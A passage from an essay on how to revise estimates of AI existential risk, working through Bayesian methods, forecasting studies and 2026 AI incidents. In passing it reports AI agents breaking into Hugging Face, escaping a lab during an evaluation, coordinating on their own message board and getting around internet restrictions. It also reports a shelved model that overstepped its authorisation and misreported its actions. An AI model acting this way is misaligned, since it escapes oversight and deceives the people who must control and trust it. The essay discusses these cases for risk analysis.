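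The participants were not obviously wrong to keep their estimates, since people who already know the other side's arguments learn nothing from hearing them again. But the participants also learned that capable people who had thought about the same arguments for weeks put the risk 250 times higher or lower. They could reasonably ignore that disagreement only if they had grounds to think the other side reasoned worse.

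The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament to have known answers. The superforecasters did worse on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%. But people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

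Scholars in other fields do not change their minds much more easily. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave complicated answers.

These studies mostly show how people react to arguments. The sceptics in the 2023 project tended to distrust arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration, so it might change their views more than eight weeks of debate did.

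### Reasons to protect an old estimate

People may also revise too little because they don't want to believe that the risk is higher, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Someone who works for an AI company, owns its shares or has friends there would face awkward questions if they decided the company was dangerous. In the comments under *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, one reader argues that people are extremely good at persuading themselves that what benefits them is right, especially when the rewards are as high as at AI companies. This explanation is plausible, but the comment doesn't measure the effect. Some people can resist the pressure, as Kokotajlo did when he put most of his family's wealth at risk by leaving OpenAI.

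Publishing an estimate creates a similar pressure, because raising it later means admitting that it was too low. Forecasters may also have reputations to protect. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander considers whether experts in the 2022 tournament were subconsciously guarding their prestige, and whether superforecasters lean towards low numbers because nobody can collect a prize for predicting the end of the world. Robins and Carlsmith both published large upward corrections, but people who keep an outdated estimate are much harder to notice.

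Someone can revise too little or too much without breaking Bayes' rule, by choosing the likelihoods after the event. In the running example, the person gave a careful and competent company a 10% chance of the accident, which raised their risk estimate from 13% to 21%. A person who works in the industry might decide afterwards that such accidents happen even to the best companies and put the chance at 30%, which raises the estimate only to 16%. A person who dislikes the industry might decide that no careful company would let this happen and put the chance at 2%, which raises it to 25%. Both have calculated correctly and can sincerely say that they followed the evidence.

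### A belief that was not felt

The "in my bones" post is an unusually candid account of underestimating a risk. Its author had accepted that AI would transform the world, but expected unemployment, instability and mass surveillance more than extinction. While helping to make a video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the author found it increasingly silly, and scoffed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape from a lab in the middle of an evaluation, which is very similar to what OpenAI's agents then did.

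The author now admits that the earlier estimate of 5 to 15% came from feeling more than from reasoning, and blames a lack of technical understanding and the wish for an emotionally tolerable position. The belief that nothing so extreme would happen had served as a "protective emotional buffer", which the vividness of the attack removed. The author became frightened but also felt less inner conflict, because there was no longer an intellectual case for worry to reconcile with a deep sense that life would go on as before. One reader of the post recognised the same split between head and heart, and said that METR's report on Anthropic had ended it for them. (Carlsmith describes a similar gap between his own felt and stated beliefs.)

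Three of the author's beliefs changed:

- Released models had seemed well behaved, but the author now thinks this is mostly due to fragile outer safeguards.
- The companies turned out to be more reckless than the author had thought possible.
- Society may have only six months to two years in which to react, whereas the author had been counting on five to ten.

The attack is good evidence for the first two, but the third depends mainly on how fast AI is improving. The second is slightly puzzling, because the author had always been more sceptical of AI companies than many colleagues were. Perhaps the author had doubted the companies' motives, and was surprised by how little OpenAI knew about what its own agents were doing.

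The post gives no new number, but it allows a rough guess. The author regards a serious loss of control as the default outcome, though he or she thinks it is probably more likely than not that people will change course. If loss of control were certain without a change of course, and the chance of a change were 60%, the risk would be 40%. That is several times the old estimate, and the author attributes much of the difference to removing the buffer. The increase may therefore reflect the correction of an old mistake more than new evidence from the attack.

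A gut feeling that was too calm before the attack can be too alarmed after it. The author seems aware of this, and writes that the new determination "ironically" comes from the gut, where the doubts used to be. In the post, the author tries to replace feelings with explicit reasons, but doesn't show how those reasons combine into an estimate.

*Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months*, from September 2026, describes an equally physical reaction. When its author learned of the attack in late July, they were visibly shaken and spent the evening curled up. Less than three months earlier, they had written that they agreed with most points of view on AI and that events would show which were right.

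This author had a second reason for changing their mind, unrelated to the attack. A year earlier, they had thought there was a good chance that language models would stall. Since then, after more than forty years of programming, they had built four polished apps without writing any code. They also gave more credence to Dario Amodei's other predictions because he had correctly predicted in mid-2025 how good the models would become at coding. One correct prediction is limited evidence that a forecaster is reliable, particularly when his company profits from people believing him, but the author's experience with the apps directly tested their own earlier belief about stalling.

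The author reacted strongly before most of the facts were public. The author later learned of OpenAI's basic security errors and of similar incidents at Anthropic, and concluded that the attack was much worse than people had good reason to believe in July. These discoveries are evidence, but someone who already knows "in my soul" that an event is bad, as the author puts it, may not notice details that suggest otherwise. The author also decided to start joining protests. That could be sensible even at a fairly low estimate of the risk, so we can't infer from it how far the author's estimate moved.

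### When alarm counts as evidence

A one-hour event can change newcomers' estimates more than eight weeks of debate changed the forecasters' estimates. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median estimate of existential risk, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change was smaller than this suggests, since the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

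Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People with less prior knowledge also tended to gain more confidence in their answers.

Newcomers had the most to learn, so it was reasonable for them to change their estimates the most. But they knew Soares had come to argue that the danger was great, and a skilled advocate can argue persuasively even for a false conclusion. His talk should have raised their estimates only if his case was better than they had expected. Perhaps it was, and one talk can't show whether audiences are generally too easy to persuade. Some listeners may also have felt pressure to report a higher number, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

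People also take cues from their peers. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mainly because people would infer that their peers had learned something important. That inference is sensible if the peers judge independently. If one colleague's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the alarm of five colleagues who each studied the evidence separately has a combined ratio of 7.6, but if four of them are alarmed only because the first one is, the ratio is still 1.5.

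Such chains of trust can be long. One forum commenter describes spending years recruiting for a secret research programme without the expertise to tell whether its research was good. The commenter trusted a friend's judgement, and the friend trusted Yudkowsky's. After a frightening incident, a whole community can become alarmed because its members trust one another's judgement, even though only a few have read the technical reports.

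Hostility to AI companies can distort a revision as much as loyalty to them. Someone may object to these companies for using artists' work without permission or threatening jobs, but neither is good evidence about whether OpenAI monitors its agents. Hostility also tempts people to read every action in the worst way. The "in my bones" post accuses OpenAI of covering things up and disclosing them only when outsiders forced it to. This is partly fair, since Hugging Face revealed the attack first, but OpenAI accepted responsibility promptly once it knew and later let outside investigators see its records. The post also assumes that the other companies are also ignorant of what their agents are doing, "to varying extents", although there is much less evidence about them.

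### People who became less worried

After GPT-4's release in March 2023, some worried people lowered their estimates because governments reacted more strongly than they had expected. Six of the 11 concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered theirs during the project, and three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

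A forum commenter who was about to join AISI lowered their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from around 30% to around 25% for much the same reason. GPT-4 had hardly surprised this commenter, apart from its ability to handle images, but they had not expected it to surprise governments. The revision is justified if the governments' reaction is about 1.3 times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't, which seems a modest claim.

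Some downward revisions are larger. The forum writer who went from 5% to 1% would need evidence with a ratio of about 5 to justify the change, which is stronger than the accident in the running example. The writer's reasons included growing public dislike of AI and the prospect that many companies would share the revenue, making it easier for governments to keep any one of them in check. The writer marked several other considerations as uncertain or as increasing the risk, and said the post had taken about 30 minutes to write. Critics would rightly have called it an overreaction if a pessimist had gone from 1% to 5% on a similar basis.

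Some people think pessimists have been too slow to accept good news. In one forum discussion, a participant argued that "doomers" had been far too gloomy about governance before ChatGPT and had not learned enough from this mistake, which should also have made them less confident in their own theories and in high estimates of p(doom). A pessimist admitted having been generally pessimistic about government action from about 2018 to 2021, but replied that the right level of pessimism remained to be seen, because governments might still intervene and make things catastrophically worse. Another commenter conceded that, contrary to their earlier belief, some developments had alarmed a good number of people before it was too late, and resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where he had no clearly stated model behind it.

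The reply is partly reasonable, since a government can pay attention and still choose bad policies. But it doesn't defend the prediction that governments would pay no attention, which was wrong. People who would have become more worried if governments had ignored GPT-4 should have become less worried when they didn't. The adversarial collaboration is slight evidence against the general charge, because more than half of the concerned group lowered their estimates within about three months of GPT-4's release.

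The events of 2026 are a new test of whether people treat good and bad news alike. In the running example, the company's decision to pause training brings the estimate back down from 21% to 17%. Someone who raises their estimate after the accident but dismisses the pause as public relations ends up four points too high, unless they can explain why a careless company would have been just as likely to pause.

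## Methods for revising a belief fully

People who treat good and bad news differently rarely notice, so resolving to be fair doesn't help much. In most of the methods below, a person writes something down before knowing what it will imply, which makes a slanted revision easier to catch. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on estimates of existential risk, but people can learn similar habits. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that about an hour of training made participants in a political forecasting tournament 8 to 10% more accurate. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen, combine several sources and revise when news arrives.

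### Writing down expectations first

This method needs only a headline, such as "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face". Before reading on, the person writes down how probable the event was under each hypothesis about the company. They do the same for one or two details that the article will probably settle. Then they read the article and calculate the revision with the numbers they wrote down.

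For example, they might estimate a 20% chance that a careful and competent company would have seen an earlier warning and let the test continue, and a 60% chance that any other company would have. When they learn about the alert of 27 June, they have already fixed the likelihood ratio at 3.

The method stops people from choosing likelihoods to suit a conclusion. It works badly when the headline reveals the most important detail, and it can't cover details that nobody thought to ask about. Hardly anyone would have written down a probability that the agents had set up their own message board. For a surprise like this, the person can describe the hypotheses to a friend who hasn't heard the news and ask the friend for likelihoods.

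### Starting the estimate again

Someone who only ever adjusts an old number keeps whatever was wrong with it. To avoid this, they can put the old number out of sight and estimate the risk as if they were meeting all the evidence for the first time:

1. Give each hypothesis the probability it deserved before any of the evidence.
2. Sort the evidence, including evidence from years ago, into groups that share a cause.
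3. Choose likelihoods for each group and apply them once.
4. Work out the overall estimate, and only then compare it with the old one.

The result is a second estimate, and the person usually has to explain why it differs from the first. The new estimate isn't necessarily better, because the old one may include a good argument that the person has since forgotten, and the new one may reflect a single week of frightening news. The prior in the first step is also partly a guess, and nobody can fully set aside an estimate they have been repeating for years.

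Yudkowsky describes a more demanding version in *Crisis of Faith* (2008). He recommends it for beliefs that someone has held for a long time, has defended in public or spent money on, and would find painful to lose. These signs show that the person would have trouble rejecting the belief if it were false, not that it is false. An employee's trust in their AI company can have all of these signs, and so can the conviction of someone who has spent ten years warning that AI will kill everyone.

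In a crisis of faith, as Yudkowsky describes it, a person rests the day before, sets aside several uninterrupted hours and tries to do without their usual arguments. They imagine what a sceptic would say and how the sceptic would answer their reply, and they look for the most painful thought. Yudkowsky says the exercise is a real crisis of faith only if it could just as easily go either way.

That condition is hard to meet. A commenter in *that crisis thing seems pretty useful* suggests that the exercise may put too much pressure on people to drop even correct beliefs in order to look rational. The commenter also doubts that most people can learn to use the technique regularly and correctly just by reading about it. A person revising a risk estimate can also discover that their 10% was badly reasoned and still not know what to replace it with.

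### Conclusions that rested on the old belief

After changing their opinion of the companies, the person lists everything they concluded or decided while they held the old one. For each item, they ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion with the new opinion. If not, they work it out again.

Old posts, messages and plans are a better guide to past reasoning than memory, since people tend to remember their conclusions longer than their reasons. Even someone who has published their reasoning can miss a connection, as Robins may have done when he corrected only one of the two figures that relied on developers' self-interest.

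The list will never be complete, and some items won't change. A person who wanted outside inspectors when their estimate was 13% will still want them at 21%. These items are still worth marking "no change" to show that the person has considered them.

### Imagining the opposite news

To check a revision before making it, a person can name the opposite event, estimate how likely it had been, and ask what they would have believed if it had happened. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by the probability of each event, must equal the old estimate.

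Suppose a safety researcher resigns from an AI company in protest, and someone raises their risk estimate from 13% to 16%. Such resignations are fairly common, so they had given one a 75% chance this year. Their estimates with and without a resignation, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the original 13%. A year without a resignation would therefore have had to lower their estimate to 4%: 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 4% = 13%. Almost nobody would lower their estimate that much after a year without a resignation, so the rise to 16% is too large. If such a year would have lowered their estimate to 12%, a resignation should raise it only to 13.3%.

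The check is quick, and it identifies people who count bad news but ignore its absence. However, it only works if they answer honestly about a situation that did not occur. The event must also have a clear opposite, and "OpenAI published a reassuring essay" doesn't have one.

### Conditional trees

A person can record in advance how possible events would change their estimate of AI risk, so that they don't have to reconstruct this later. For each event, they write down the chance that it happens by a set date, their estimate if it does, and their estimate if it doesn't. When the event happens or the date passes, they adopt the estimate they wrote for that outcome or explain why they no longer accept it. This makes it harder to explain away a warning.

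The Forecasting Research Institute has developed this into a formal method. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then looked for events, typically one by 2030, one by 2050 and one by 2070, that had at least a 10% chance and would change this estimate a lot. These events form a tree, in which the chance of each later event depends on whether the earlier ones happened. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise criteria, and used quick forecasts to choose which questions to include in longer surveys.

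The questions were ranked by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question scores low if it is about an alarming but extremely unlikely event, or about a likely event that would barely change the estimate. Eight superforecasters rated the questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030. On average, those questions were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

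Answering even a good question removes very little uncertainty. The best question for 2030 would remove an average of 3.6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. In the running example, learning whether the accident would happen removed an average of about 2%, although the accident itself raised the estimate by 8 percentage points.

The next table gives the average chance each group assigned to four events, and the average factor by which each event would multiply their estimate of extinction risk. The initial estimates averaged 0.25% among the superforecasters and 17% among the experts, who were mostly worried about AI.

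| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 16%, × 13 | 37%, × 1.9 |
| By 2030, after a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading lab's AI behaved deceptively | 32%, × 3.2 | 66%, × 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 38%, × 2.4 | 54%, × 1.4 |
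| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 6%, × 23 | not asked |

The factor of 13 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, which is half of their current estimate. If 2030 passes without such an event, they should therefore halve their estimate. People who name a dramatic event that would change their mind seldom notice that they have also committed to becoming less worried if it doesn't happen.

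The survey software checked for a related mistake. The chance of an event times the risk after it can't be more than the overall risk, so the software asked anyone who broke this rule to revise their answers. (The superforecasters' averages in the second row break it slightly, since 0.32 × 3.2 is more than 1, but only because they combine different people's answers.)

The attack on Hugging Face resembles the event in the second row, though it may not meet the question's exact criteria. If it does, the superforecasters have said that their estimates should roughly triple, while the experts' estimates should hardly change.

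The institute hopes to find out in 2030, when the first questions resolve, whether forecasters will do what they said. Thinking about a tree may also change the estimate it is supposed to explain. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters assigned probabilities to all sixteen combinations of four events. Two of them had raised their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or the intervening news was responsible.

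The full method is too much work for one person, but three or four events are enough for a private version. Anyone can also forecast on four of the institute's most informative questions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Likelihoods from someone who disagrees

Someone revising their estimate can also keep their sympathies out of the likelihoods by asking a person who disagrees with them about AI companies to choose them. They explain the hypotheses and the event, then ask how probable the event was under each hypothesis, without revealing their own numbers or asking for an overall risk estimate. They then combine the other person's likelihoods with their own priors.

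If the answer hardly changes, the two people must disagree about something else, such as the priors or the conditional risks. If it changes a lot, they can discuss the likelihood they disagree about most. A forum post, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests a similar exchange in which one person borrows the structure of another's model and fills in their own probabilities. This can reveal a factor the borrower had never considered.

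Imagining what the other side would say is not enough. When McCaslin and colleagues were choosing questions, five of their teammates and collaborators stood in for the worried experts, whose views they knew from extensive contact. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' ratings were strongly *negatively* correlated with the ratings the experts later gave. The samples were tiny, but most people who think they understand their opponents have had much less contact with them than the stand-ins had with the experts.

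The other person may also be biased, so there is no reason to adopt their likelihoods outright. Their likelihoods are useful for showing how much the result depends on who chose the likelihoods.

### One large revision or many small ones

These methods leave open how quickly a person should revise a belief. In *The Importance of Saying "Oops"* (2007), Yudkowsky argues for a single large revision, because people who admit only small mistakes make only small changes. His example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, whose executives never admitted a large mistake. They treated each disaster as a good idea that had unluckily failed, and looked for a way to hide it on the balance sheet. Yudkowsky writes that he once gave up a mistaken belief of his own just as grudgingly, conceding as little as possible each time, and that he could have moved much faster by admitting the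 whole error at once.

He picked cases in which the belief was wrong, so they can't show how often a person who is quick to say "oops" abandons a correct belief.

In another essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing, Yudkowsky recommends lowering confidence in a belief a little when a little evidence counts against it, then waiting for more evidence. If the belief is true, supporting evidence should soon bring the confidence back up.

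The two essays are compatible because they deal with different situations. Someone who finds a mistake in their reasoning has no reason to correct it gradually. When the person in the running example realised that their opinion of the companies implied 13%, they should have stopped saying 10% that day. When someone gets new evidence, the size of the update should depend on the likelihood ratio, and it may be tiny or enormous. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether someone takes in ten reports one at a time or all together. But someone who rounds 13.4% back to 13% after each report can read all ten without ever changing their estimate.

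Atanasov and colleagues tested which habits correlate with accurate forecasts. They studied 515 volunteers who answered questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. Half of the 481 questions stayed open for 81 days or less. The volunteers could revise their forecasts whenever they liked.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. To keep luck on particular questions from creating a pattern, they measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. The average scores were:

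| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

Someone who always gave the right answer a probability of 62% would score about 0.29, and someone who always gave it 54% would score about 0.43. "Frequent" only means more than 1.6 forecasts per question, including the first, and "small" means an average change of less than 19 percentage points.

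The forecasters who revised in small steps did so largely because their first forecasts were already good, so their accuracy doesn't show that smaller revisions help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones. Frequent revision is more likely to be useful in itself, because people who revised often started out no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate.

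The result may not carry over to existential risk. The tournament's questions were settled within months, so participants saw their scores and could learn from them. They could also start from the record of similar events, so small corrections were enough. Nobody will ever score an estimate of human extinction, and a person who starts with a bad estimate and revises it in small steps will have a bad estimate for a long time. Weekly revisions to an unscored estimate may also reflect little more than the person's mood.

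Atanasov and colleagues say their findings may not apply where large shifts are much more common, and give the example of drug trials, in which most of the information comes from a few results. News about AI companies is partly like this, since outsiders learned more from OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation, both published on 26 August, than they had from weeks of commentary.

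*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for revising less than Bayes' rule requires. The rule extracts all the information that a set of hypotheses allows, which typically leads to wrong conclusions if none of the hypotheses is true. Smaller revisions limit the error, but they have to be held back more as observations accumulate. The three hypotheses in the running example are certainly too simple. After ten independent accidents, the calculation would make the person 85% sure that the companies are not careful, even if the real cause were something the hypotheses leave out. After only one or two accidents, however, there is little false confidence to restrain, and deliberately small revisions would mainly delay learning.

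### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of these methods because it was favourable news about a company that people had just become more worried about. Suppose the person in the running example has an estimate of 21% after the accident and has not yet accounted for any of OpenAI's pauses.

People revising an estimate of AI risk can write down their likelihoods after seeing the headline but before reading the company's explanation. They take it as given that the model had serious faults, and estimate how likely each kind of company was to find those faults before release and then shelve the model.

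| | Careful and competent | Willing but not competent | Not careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the faults | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of then shelving the model | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of both | 72% | 48% | 24% |
| Probability before the news | 26% | 43% | 32% |
| Probability after the news | 40% | 44% | 16% |

With the same conditional risks as before (5%, 20% and 35%), the overall estimate falls from 21% to 16.5%.

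The first row accounts for a less competent company being more likely to miss a fault, though even a careless one tests whether its product works. The 80% allows for a careful company that instead repairs the model and releases it a little late.

The 40% for careless companies is the figure most open to dispute. It is fairly high because the faults were also bad for business. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond what it was authorised to do and did not always disclose its actions accurately, and few customers would want that. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had also just suspended tool use by its most capable models, so an October launch would have been awkward anyway.

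On the other hand, shelving the model did have drawbacks for OpenAI. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, which customers would have liked. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. If careless companies often did this for commercial reasons, such cases would presumably be more common.

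Next, the person imagines that the company had released the model and outsiders had then found the same faults. Using the same figures, they would have raised their estimate to 25%. They had given the shelving a 46% chance, so the weighted average of the two estimates is 0.46 × 16.5% + 0.54 × 25%, or about 21%, which matches their starting estimate. Anyone who would have been alarmed by the release but dismisses the shelving as a publicity stunt fails this check.

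They also ask two people who disagree about OpenAI. A critic thinks a careless company would have shelved such a poor product just as readily as a careful one, and so raises the 40% to 80%. The estimate then falls only to 19%. An admirer puts the chance of shelving it at 90% for a careful company and 10% for a careless one, which also lowers the estimate, to 13%.

The calculation so far leaves out the bad news that OpenAI had trained a model more deceptive than its predecessor. If a careful and competent company had a 30% chance of producing such a model and any other company had a 40% chance, the estimate rises from 16.5% to 18%. The person might also raise the conditional risks, because Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment. If the persistence that customers want tends to make models overstep their limits, alignment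 may be harder than the person had assumed.

Recalculating the estimate from the original priors gives the same 16.5% if the person includes only the accident and the shelving. But a list of all the evidence would also include OpenAI's decision to pause training, which by itself lowered the estimate to 17%. The pause and the shelving are not independent, since the same public pressure could have produced both. Treating them as independent would lower the estimate to 13.7%. If the person assumes that a company that has already paused is more likely to shelve a model (90% for the first two kinds of company and 70% for careless ones), the estimate is 14.5%.

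The person then reviews their other conclusions. They can be somewhat more confident that a company's tests will reveal a disobedient model and that the company will act on the results. They have learned much less about whether it can control the models it runs internally, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. Jain said the company has a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users, so a model that falls short might still be used internally. The incident of 20 September provides better evidence about internal control. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent had got around its internet restrictions, and according to Mint, the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. This incident calls for a separate revision that counts both the escape and the quick response.

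Finally, they write down what would change their mind next. For example, OpenAI might release the model, perhaps under another name, by the end of 2026 without showing that it now passes the tests it failed. They might give this a 10% chance if the company is careful and competent, 25% if it is willing but not competent, and 60% if it is not careful. Such a release would raise their estimate from 16.5% to 24%, and if none happened by then, their estimate would fall to 14%. OpenAI has not said publicly which two safety evaluations the model did worse on, so the person should also decide now what they would accept as proof that it has passed.
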